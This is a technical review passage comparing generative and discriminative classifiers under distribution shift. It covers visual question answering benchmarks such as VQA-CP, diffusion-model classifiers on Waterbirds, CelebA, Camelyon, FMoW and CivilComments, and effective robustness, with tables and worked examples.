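The program chooses the training groups to cover as much of the test vocabulary as possible. About 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The training and test images come from the same collection.

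Suppose a small dataset has 100 questions beginning "What color is the", with 50 answers of "white", 30 of "black" and 20 of "red", and 100 questions beginning "Is there a", with 70 answers of "yes" and 30 of "no". The program might put the "white", "red" and "yes" groups in training and the "black" and "no" groups in the test. A model that ignores the image and always gives the most common training answer for the question type would score 60% on a random split and zero on this split. A model that works out the answer from the image for 70% of questions, and gives the most common training answer for the rest, would score 70% + 30% × 60% = 88% on the random split. It would score only 70% on the new split, because its guesses would always be wrong.

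In the real data the human annotators sometimes disagree, so a guess from the prior still earns a little credit. Giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 32.1% on VQAv2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP. The accuracy of MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* also presents GVQA, a model that identifies what is in the image separately from what sort of answer the question needs. Its accuracy fell by only 17 points, from 48.2% to 31.3%, but MCB was more accurate on both tests.

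The correction for changed label frequencies that worked for flu and colds does not work here, even if the new frequencies are known, because it rescales each label's old frequency. In this example, "black" has an old frequency of zero for questions beginning "What color is the". A strict generative classifier would have no examples of these questions with the answer "black" to learn from. Either kind of model has to apply what it learned about "black" from other question types, such as "What color are the".

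### ALBEF with and without pretraining

Agrawal and colleagues tested ALBEF on VQA-CP with both kinds of output and three amounts of multimodal pretraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| ALBEF version | Pretraining images | VQAv2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | None | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Decoder | None | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| Classifier | 4 million | 70.0 | 44.4 | 25.6 |
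| Decoder | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| Classifier | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Decoder | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

Without pretraining, the decoder was less accurate than the classifier on both tests, and its accuracy dropped slightly more. With pretraining, it was more accurate on both, and its drop was 3.8 or 2.6 points smaller. Pretraining on 4 million images raised the decoder's VQA-CP score by 12.6 points and the classifier's by 4.3. Writing the answer as text therefore brought no benefit by itself, and the decoder's pretrained weights could explain the whole difference.

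These figures allow a rough check for effective robustness. Agrawal and colleagues also tested two ViLBERT classifiers, which scored 66.7% and 67.0% on VQAv2 and 42.5% and 42.9% on VQA-CP. A straight line fitted to those two and the three ALBEF classifiers passes within half a point of all five. Given the two pretrained decoders' accuracy on VQAv2, the line predicts VQA-CP scores of 45.6% and 46.4%, but they scored 3.6 and 3.2 points higher. The decoder without pretraining scored 1.8 points lower than predicted. Five classifiers are few for a trend, and the experiment included no ViLBERT decoder, so the evidence comes from a single network. Still, the pretrained decoders seem more robust to this shift than their VQAv2 accuracy would suggest.

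### Subtracting the prior

Agrawal and colleagues compare these models with CF-VQA, a method built to counter language bias. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020), which introduced the method, reports 63.54% on VQAv2 and 53.55% on VQA-CP, a drop of 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues' table swaps the two scores, so CF-VQA appears to improve under the shift.

CF-VQA trains three networks together. One receives only the question, one only the image, and one both. To answer, it computes each answer's score from all three, then subtracts the score that the answer would get from the question alone:

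adjusted score = score(question, image) − score(question only)

Suppose someone asks what colour the bananas are, and the photograph shows green ones. With the image, "yellow" scores −0.2 and "green" −0.3, where higher is better, so an ordinary model would answer "yellow". From the question alone, "yellow" scores −0.4 and "green" −1.8. Subtracting these question-only scores from the scores with the image gives 0.2 for "yellow" and 1.5 for "green", so CF-VQA answers "green".

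The underlying model, UpDn, is an answer classifier that predates the current pretrained networks. On its own it scored 63.5% on VQAv2 and 39.7% on VQA-CP, a drop of about 24 points, similar to the drops for the ALBEF and ViLBERT classifiers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that building in knowledge of the bias helps more than a newer architecture or more pretraining.

Almost all of CF-VQA's improvement on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 91.2%. Accuracy rose from 11.9% to 13.0% on questions about numbers and fell from 46.1% to 45.0% on all other questions. If the method had made the model rely more on the image in general, accuracy on questions about colours and objects should have improved too.

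### High scores without looking at the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) explains how a method can do so well on yes/no questions. In VQA-CP, the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. If "yes" is the usual training answer to one type of question, "no" is usually right in the test. A method that pushes the model away from the common training answers therefore pushes it towards the right ones, whatever the image shows.

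They demonstrated this with a program that uses only the question's opening words, not the image. It counts how often each answer occurs in the training data for each question type, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its frequency. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" nine times out of ten. This program scored 83.3% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP and 49.3% on the number questions, better than any published method they compared it with. It scored close to zero on all other questions.

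Another of their baselines trains an ordinary classifier and discards its highest-scoring answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%. It cut overall accuracy from 64.7% to 30.9% on questions held out from the training set, where the answer frequencies had not changed.

Researchers usually check for such damage by training a second copy of the model on VQAv2 and reporting its score there, but this misses much of it. VQAv2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so its answer frequencies are more even and inverting them lowers accuracy less. Teney, Kafle and colleagues measured this with their own method, which penalises the model for giving the right answer when shown a random image. In its strongest form, the method raised VQA-CP accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4%. Accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell by 10.5 points, but a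 copy retrained on VQAv2 lost only 2.7 points.

*Counterfactual VQA* makes this kind of check. CF-VQA scores about the same as UpDn on VQAv2, which the paper takes as evidence that the method does not over-correct. But that score comes from a retrained copy of the model, so it doesn't rule out a large drop in accuracy on questions with the original skewed frequencies.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues also found that many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. They recommend holding out 8,000 training questions, so that the same trained model can also be tested on the answer frequencies it saw in training. They also recommend judging methods only on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, because guessing rarely succeeds on them. A milder version of their random-image method gained 2.0 points on those questions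 in the VQA-CP test set and lost 2.3 on the held-out ones. They regard this result as a possible real improvement.

This criticism applies more to CF-VQA than to ALBEF or ViLBERT, which contain nothing designed for VQA-CP. But Agrawal and colleagues report only overall scores, so the pretrained decoder's lead of four or five points could come from any type of question. VQA-CP is also still used mostly to test classifiers. Two 2025 papers, *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* and *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, used it to test methods built on UpDn.

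### Overfitting to answers and to wording

To find out why accuracy falls on new data, Agrawal and colleagues read through wrong answers from their cross-dataset experiments. They took the 30 answers that contributed most to each drop, leaving out any missing from the training data, and examined 20 randomly chosen failures.

Some errors followed the answer frequencies in the training data. ViLBERT's classifier, trained on VQAv2, often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose correct answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, although his head was bare.

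Other failures seemed to depend on the form of the question. Most VQAv2 training questions with the answer "chair" ask what someone is sitting on, while most of those in GQA ask what kind of furniture something is. The VQAv2-trained classifier got 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQAv2 and 38% on GQA. When a classifier trained on GQA was tested on Visual Genome, where the questions often leave out the word "animal", its accuracy fell by 47 points on "dog" and 43 on "cat". Sometimes the model gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "woman" when asked whether a person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed.

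The wording is a plausible cause, but the images change along with the questions, so these comparisons do not isolate its effect. The chairs in the GQA photographs might be harder to recognise.

All these examples come from ViLBERT's classifier. Agrawal and colleagues also looked at failures of ALBEF's decoder and say the other models behave similarly, but they don't count how often each kind of model makes each kind of mistake.

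Their analysis of answer frequencies comes closest to measuring overfitting separately. For each pair of datasets, they ranked the shared answers by how much accuracy each one lost when the training data changed, giving more weight to answers with more test questions. They then correlated this ranking with how much rarer each answer had become in training. A correlation of 1 would mean that answers always lost more accuracy the rarer they became, and 0 would mean no relationship.

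Averaged over the 12 dataset pairs, the correlation is 0.34 for ALBEF's classifier and 0.36 for its decoder. For ViLBERT, the values are 0.39 and 0.37. By this measure, the classifiers and decoders depend almost equally on answer frequency. The measure is indirect, because having fewer training examples also makes rare answers harder. Still, the results don't support the hypothesis's third claim, that decoders lose less accuracy because they overfit less.

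### Recent models that write their answers

Most current vision-language models generate their answers as text, but this has not closed the gap. *FRAMES-VQA* gives the most detailed results. It fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a text-generating model with 3 billion parameters, on VQAv2 and tested it on nine other datasets. The table shows six of the ten scores, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

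| Test set | How it differs from VQAv2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Same source | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The same questions in other words | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| VQA-CE | Only questions on which common shortcuts fail | 30.7 | 71.7 |
| AdVQA | Questions that people wrote to make a model fail | 30.5 | 49.8 |
| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| VizWiz | Photographs and questions from blind people | 16.8 | 22.9 |

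The model also scored 86.2% on VQA-CP, almost the same as on VQAv2. *FRAMES-VQA* trained it on the ordinary VQAv2 training set, so it never trained on the skewed frequencies. It had probably also trained on many of the test questions, because the VQA-CP test set takes its questions from VQAv2's training and validation sets. The score therefore does not show that the model had overcome the answer prior.

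VQA-CE is a better test of shortcuts. The model scored 23.7 points lower there than on VQAv2 before fine-tuning, and 14.6 points lower after. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from harder questions, or from shortcuts learned in pretraining, rather than from overfitting to VQAv2. Rephrasing the questions, however, lowered the score by 4.3 points before fine-tuning and 7.4 points after, which is clearer evidence than the "chair" example that fine-tuning can make a model depend on the phrasing of its training questions.

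To test a shift in the answers alone, *FRAMES-VQA* used GQA and a variant called GQA-OOD. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the GQA training set, PaliGemma scored 67.0% on GQA and 54.0% on GQA-OOD, a difference of 13.0 points. Again, most of the difference existed before fine-tuning, when it was 12.1 points.

A model that writes its answers can still overfit badly. The results in the table come from LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they average 75.1% on the six test sets closest to VQAv2. When *FRAMES-VQA* trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data, the score on VQAv2 rose to 95.8%, but the average on the same six test sets fell to 60.7%. The two runs also differ in the amount of data, but the output was text in both.

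Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, looked at what such a model learns during training. They followed LLaVA-1.5, another text-generating model, through instruction tuning, the stage in which it learns to respond to requests about images. At each point they measured how much more probable the correct responses had become, first with the image and then without it:

gain with image = log [p(response | request, image) / p₀(response | request, image)]

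gain without image = log [p(response | request) / p₀(response | request)]

Here p₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The two gains were nearly identical throughout, and Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came mainly from text. Some of that improvement may be harmless, because a model that learns the usual length and style of a response will assign the response a higher probability with or without the image. But if the response is a single word such as "yellow", a gain without the image is what we would expect if the model had learned an answer prior.

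The effect persists in newer models. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied nine of them, including several from the Qwen3-VL family. They recorded the answer each model gave from the text alone, then hid different parts of the image and question to measure whether each part moved the model towards that answer or away from it. The resulting score is high when the question moved the model towards its text-only answer and the image did little to counter it. On a benchmark for language priors, accuracy was 96% for the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and 15% for the highest-scoring tenth.

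We should expect a strong relationship on questions where the text suggests the wrong answer, such as the colour of a banana that isn't yellow. Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the prior causes some of the errors. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues added a penalty for high scores when training eight models, average accuracy rose by 4.5 points.

Current models also make more mistakes when the image changes but the correct answer doesn't. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, used an image generator to place the objects from VQAv2 and GQA questions in unusual scenes, such as a cow wearing a crown. They kept the versions that were hardest for a weaker model, and the accuracy of eight vision-language models fell by about 23%. An object detector checked that the answer was still visible, but in a sample of 699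 images generated for a related classification task, it passed 79 in which people could not find the object. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers.

None of these recent studies compares a model that writes its answers with a matching model that chooses from a list. They show that large drops remain when a model writes its answers, but not whether the drops would be larger if it chose from a list.

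## Diffusion and language-model classifiers on five shifted datasets

Diffusion models and language models can estimate how probable a whole photograph or text is under each label, which makes classical generative classifiers practical. Models that generate answers to visual questions, by contrast, do not have to model the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained classical generative classifiers on five datasets whose test data differ from the training data. Their results are the strongest published support for the hypothesis that generative models generalise better out of distribution, although earlier work had given good reasons to doubt that the approach would help.

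### How little of an image depends on its label

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, pointed out that training a model to predict images gives it very little reason to use their labels. The loss splits into two parts:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first part of the loss measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label from the image. With ten equally common labels, the second part is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for a model that ignores the label. Fetaya and colleagues' model of CIFAR-10 needed 3.47 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image, or about 10,700 bits in total. Learning to use the label perfectly would therefore lower the loss by only about 0.03%.

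The classifier was a flow model, which converts an image into a simple code through reversible steps and can compute the image's exact probability. Without extra weight on the label in its training loss, it scored 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding that weight raised its accuracy to 83.2% but made it slightly worse at predicting images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, it scored 96.9% without the extra weight.

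The likely reason for the difference is how much of the image the label determines. Most of a digit's pixels are settled once we know it is a 3, whereas photographs labelled "cat" can still differ in the cat's position, its pose and everything behind it. To test this, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. With extra weight on the label, accuracy stayed at 98%, but the model's probabilities failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. Unlike on plain MNIST, the model did not assign a lower probability to a blend of two images than to a real one.

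This objection complicates the saturating-loss argument. A generative loss keeps training the model after the label is obvious, but most of what the model then learns may be about the background.

Other early results were also discouraging. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used close relatives of diffusion models and achieved the best CIFAR-10 accuracy of any generative classifier at the time. But on images with common kinds of damage, these classifiers were "only slightly, if at all, more robust" than discriminative ones. *Chroma-VAE* found that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning, and instead used one to isolate the shortcut in a small part of the model's internal representation of the image.

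### Classifying by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes an image x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The noise level t runs from 1 to 1,000, and aₜ falls as t rises, so less of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image and the label, and learns to predict the noise.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how to classify images with such a network without training it further. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, adds noise to the test image, predicts that noise under each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

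error(y) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − predicted noise(xₜ, y)‖²

The error stands in for −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly.

The method works much better if it tests every label with the same noise. Suppose the image shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog that resembles a Samoyed. One noise pattern gives an error of 0.310 under "Great Pyrenees" and 0.314 under "Samoyed", and another gives 0.190 and 0.193. The correct label has the lower error on both patterns. If the program tested "Great Pyrenees" only on the first pattern and "Samoyed" only on the second, it would compare 0.310 with 0.193 and choose the wrong breed.

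Using the same noise for every label also removes part of the problem that Fetaya and colleagues described, without changing what the network learned in training. This is because anything equally hard to predict whichever label is used cancels out of the comparison.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues applied the method to a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model scored 79.1% on ImageNet, while ResNet-101, a standard image network, scored 77.7% and ViT-B/16, the best discriminative model tested, scored 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the diffusion model scored 30.2%, ViT-B/16 20.8% and ResNet-101 4.7%.

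An important weakness of that result is that ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one discriminative network, ResNet-50, got wrong. ResNet-50 therefore scores 0.0% on them, and a diffusion model may do better partly because it makes different mistakes. On two other shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the diffusion model did no better than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) reported near-human accuracy out of distribution for classifiers made from text-to-image models. The classifier made from Imagen went by shape rather than texture 99% of the time. But these models had trained on huge collections of captioned images, so their robustness may come from the data.

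### The five datasets

Li, Kumar and Pathak avoided that problem by training every classifier from scratch on the dataset in question. They used five datasets:

- **Waterbirds** contains land birds and water birds, usually on matching backgrounds. The worst group is a kind of bird on the wrong background.
- **CelebA** contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men are rare in training.
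- **Camelyon** contains tissue slides, and the task is to detect tumours. The test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- **FMoW** contains satellite images, and the task is to identify how people use the land or building shown. The test images come from later years, and the score is for the worst region of the world.
- **CivilComments** contains online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

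The image classifier is a diffusion model that assigns each image to the class with the lowest denoising error. The text classifier is a language model trained on comments that each start with a special token for "toxic" or "non-toxic".

The standard discriminative models minimise the average error on the training labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak also tested three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. They tuned everything on in-distribution data, because in practice nobody knows which shift will occur. In the table, "shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it means accuracy at the new hospital. All figures are percentages.

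| Dataset | Standard, in distribution | Generative, in distribution | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 | 32.9 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 78.3 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 31.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 58.1 |

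The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets and the highest in-distribution accuracy on three of them. No earlier comparison of strict generative classifiers found such consistent results across so many kinds of shift.

The size of the advantage varies widely. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat standard training by 18.9 points, but it beat a simple discriminative method, training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond portraits, by only 0.5 points. The discriminative method was also more accurate in distribution, at 94.1%. Most of the improvement on CelebA therefore doesn't require modelling the image.

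On FMoW, the generative classifier was more accurate than the discriminative one both in and out of distribution, but its accuracy fell further under the shift, by 27.0 points compared with 23.6. This result supports using the generative classifier, but it is evidence against the claim that generative models lose less accuracy under a shift.

The 79.4% on Waterbirds is impressive for a model with no information about backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists higher worst-group scores, about 92%, for two discriminative methods, but these start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and use group labels.

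### Which results lie above the trend line

Effective robustness is a model's height above the trend line f that discriminative models follow:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − f(in-distribution accuracy)

Suppose the line predicts 50% out of distribution for a model that scores 90% in distribution, and 60% for a model that scores 95%. A model that scores 90% in distribution and 60% out of distribution then has an effective robustness of 10 points, while a model that scores 95% and 60% has none. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues put the diffusion model's effective robustness on ImageNet-A at 15 to 25 points.

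Li, Kumar and Pathak found effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments. Camelyon may show it too, but its results are noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie on the same line as the discriminative ones, further up. The largest improvement in the table, 47 points on Waterbirds, is therefore about what the trend predicts for a model with 96.8% in-distribution accuracy. (The trend may be uncertain at that point, because none of the discriminative methods in the main comparison exceeded 90.8%.)

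They also tested Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets in which the training and test images show different subtypes of the same categories. The generative classifiers lay above the line on both, and further above it on Entity-30.

Each discriminative point in the plots comes from a separate training run, while the diffusion points come from stages of a single run. Several diffusion points above the line therefore provide less evidence than the same number of separately trained models would.

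### Conflicting results on CivilComments

The result on CivilComments is the hardest to interpret, because the generative classifier gained 8.1 points on the worst group but lost 10.8 overall. About 89% of the comments are non-toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would beat the generative classifier's overall score of 79.8%.

A classifier can make this trade by flagging more comments as toxic. Suppose one classifier is right on 95% of non-toxic comments and 55% of toxic ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.89 × 95 + 0.11 × 55 = 90.6%. Another flags more comments and is right on 82% of the non-toxic ones and 62% of the toxic ones. Its overall accuracy is only 79.8%, but it does better on toxic comments, which are often the worst group. These rates are invented, but they reproduce both overall scores in the table, and the two classifiers could be equally good at recognising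 toxicity.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between methods for removing shortcuts from text classifiers. One method had a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% on CivilComments and another 69.3%. The lower-scoring method was more accurate than the average of three alternatives on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about each. The methods' average accuracies over all 16 groups were within 0.6 points of one another.

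The generative classifier may flag more comments because it leaves out p(y), which is equivalent to assuming that toxic comments are as common as others. A fairer test would lower the discriminative classifier's probability threshold for flagging a comment until both classifiers had the same overall accuracy, and then compare each classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found the opposite ordering on the same dataset. The table compares their largest models trained from scratch with those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. In both studies, the label-last model learned to predict both the comment and the label.

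| Study | Model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Encoder | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Label-last | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Label-first (generative) | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Kasa, Raavi and colleagues | Encoder | 91.9 | 42.2 |
| Kasa, Raavi and colleagues | Label-last | 92.1 | 54.0 |
| Kasa, Raavi and colleagues | Label-first (generative) | 90.0 | 36.7 |

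Of the three models, the label-first model has the highest worst-group accuracy in one study and the lowest in the other. The two label-first models also differ by ten points in overall accuracy, which suggests that they balance the two kinds of error differently. Li, Kumar and Pathak selected models by an accuracy that counts toxic and non-toxic comments equally, whereas Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the more common label. Both studies left out p(y), so its absence cannot fully explain the low overall accuracy in the first study.

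At the smallest size, with 3.3 million parameters, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues' label-first model scored 0% on the worst group. This result provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are what a program would get by labelling every comment non-toxic. One of their other models has the same three scores. At 30 million parameters, the label-first model had learned to do more than that, but it still scored only 27.1% on the worst group, compared with the encoder's 43.3%.

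Until someone compares the two kinds of model across the whole range of balances between the errors, CivilComments is weak evidence for either side.

### Testing possible causes

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to a more consistent training signal. To test this, they measured the gradients on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then declined. In the generative model, the gradients from the two groups stayed similar and rose slightly.

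This is what the saturation argument predicts, but a language model that ignored the label would also have steady gradients, because it could always predict some word better. A second experiment shows that a steady signal is not enough. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the label-last model in the table above both with and without the task of predicting the comment's words:

| Training objective | Overall | Worst group |
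|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Predicting the words as well as the label made almost no difference. This suggests that the generative classifier's advantage, if it is real, depends on predicting the text from the label, rather than on learning better features of the text in general. This is the most controlled comparison in the study, because all three models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the difference in overall accuracy makes the last row hard to compare with the others.

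Model size is another possible cause. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped on FMoW, but moving on to ResNet-152 did not, and neither step helped on Waterbirds or Camelyon. For text, the encoder was the larger model, with 67 million parameters to the generative classifier's 42 million. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. However, even ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, and the image models also differ in architecture. Training the diffusion model's network to predict labels directly would have been a closer test.

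The diffusion models also drew on outside data, because they work on compressed images and the network that compresses them had already been trained on other images. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced this network with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Results on CelebA also improved, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained compressor has no consistent effect across datasets. On Waterbirds, though, it accounts for more than a third of the 47-point lead over standard training.

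Finally, they gave the discriminative classifier an advantage by starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Its results improved on CelebA, the only dataset in this comparison, but it did not match the generative classifier's effective robustness.

### Is it the generative objective or the noise?

The image classifiers model the image given its label and train on noisy images, and either could make them robust. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) helps to separate the two effects with a generative classifier that doesn't remove noise. It converts an image into tokens and predicts those for a coarse version of the image first, then those for finer versions.

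They compared it with diffusion and discriminative classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories and several shifted test sets. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of objects from the same categories, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
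| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 5.1 | 46.1 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 6.8 | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 14.4 | 55.2 | 30.4 |
| Diffusion | 90.3 | 16.2 | 53.7 | 29.4 |
| Token-predicting | 89.3 | 10.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 |

The diffusion classifier and ResNet-34 are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet, so their other scores are easy to compare. The diffusion classifier beat ResNet-34 by 11.1 points on ImageNet-A and 7.6 on the drawings, but was slightly behind on ObjectNet. The token-predicting classifier also beat ResNet-34 on ImageNet-A, but was 12.1 points worse on the drawings. Each shifted test set has about 1,000 images, so a score could be off by about 3 points, which is too little to explain the 12.1-point gap.

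Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model's robustness probably comes from training on noise. Very slight noise changed 69% of an image's tokens, so they averaged the classifier's probabilities over several noisy copies of each image. This raised its accuracy on the drawings from 36.0% to 40.4%, which fits their conclusion. The earlier experiments with damaged text also fit, since the text diffusion model was usually the most robust and the label-first model was less robust than the encoder.

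The conclusion isn't certain, because Chen and colleagues' classifier differs from a diffusion model in several other ways. Training a discriminative model on similarly noisy images would test it more directly. Li, Kumar and Pathak's label-first model involves no noise, so it would be a counterexample if its result on CivilComments held up.

Evidence from medicine is still preliminary. Favero et al. (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty for Free*, found diffusion classifiers competitive with discriminative ones on chest X-rays and skin cancer images, but this result concerns accuracy more than distribution shift. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues cite a small study of synthetic brain scans by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

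### Signs of overfitting

Li, Kumar and Pathak take generative classifiers' higher in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW as a sign that they overfit less. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues had made a similar argument about ImageNet. Their diffusion model was trained with only one form of data augmentation, mirroring images, while discriminative models usually need several to avoid overfitting.

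Both arguments are indirect. A model can be more accurate on new data because it is larger or has a better architecture, so measuring overfitting requires comparing training and test performance. Li, Kumar and Pathak's appendix shows that their classifiers do overfit. On Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, the diffusion model's loss on held-out images began to rise as training continued, and its classification accuracy fell. On Camelyon, a smaller diffusion model did significantly better on data from the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, which they also attribute to overfitting. Larger models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in and out of distribution.

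These observations show that modelling the whole input does not prevent overfitting when training data are limited, but not that generative classifiers overfit more than discriminative ones. The generative classifier had its largest lead on Waterbirds, where its loss also rose, so a complete absence of overfitting cannot explain that lead.

Work on privacy suggests that generative classifiers may even memorise more than discriminative ones. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues cite a study by Makroo and colleagues (2025), which found generative text classifiers more vulnerable to attacks that reveal whether a given text was in the training set. Such attacks usually work because a model assigns unusually high probability to examples it has memorised.

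Held-out loss is still a useful guide to when to stop training, because it closely followed classification accuracy on CelebA. The quality of the generated images is a poor guide, because the CelebA model reached 90% accuracy, counting both labels equally, while its portraits still had obvious defects. To classify an image correctly, the model only needs to give it a higher probability under the right label than under the wrong one, and both probabilities can be inaccurate.

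However, the generated portraits can reveal something about shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak repeatedly generated a portrait from the same starting noise during training, and the later versions showed that the model had come to assign more probability to blond men. This suggests that the model's link between hair colour and gender had weakened, though a model can learn that blond men exist without using that fact to classify.

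### The cost of classifying one image

A ResNet classifies an image in one pass through the network. A diffusion classifier needs one pass for every combination of label and noise pattern. With two labels and 100 noise patterns, as on Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon, that is 200 passes. FMoW has 62 labels, so Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 patterns for each and then 400 more for each of the five best, a total of 8,200 passes. They describe this amount of computation as impractically high.

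The time a diffusion classifier needs per image grows quickly with the number of labels. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one image into one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, even after discarding unlikely labels early. At that rate, one graphics card would take almost four months to classify 10,000 images.

Chen and colleagues' token-predicting classifier needs 1/89 as much computation as the diffusion classifier, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is less than one point lower, but it loses the diffusion classifier's robustness to drawings. It also still needs about 1,100 times as much computation as ResNet-50. *Noise Matters* (2025) keeps the diffusion model and learns which noise to add. Including training, this took about 24% as long as averaging over five random noise patterns and was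 about 3 points more accurate.

Text takes much less compute, because a language model can compute a comment's probability in one pass per label. Visual question answering would take far more. Scoring the usual 3,129 answers with 100 noise patterns each would take 312,900 passes per question, so a diffusion classifier would need a shortlist, as Lewis and Fan's model does.

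## A worked example: when each kind of model wins

The five datasets differ in their inputs, models and kinds of shift, so it is hard to tell which property determines which kind of model wins. Li, Kumar and Pathak also ran a simulation in which they could set the strength of each feature. The generative classifier wins in some versions of the simulation and the discriminative one in others, and a little algebra explains much of the pattern.

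### Three kinds of feature

Each simulated example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and about a thousand features:

- **Core feature.** This follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- **Spurious feature.** This equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the other 10%. The number B sets its size.
- **Noise features.** The rest follow a normal distribution with mean zero and have nothing to do with the label.

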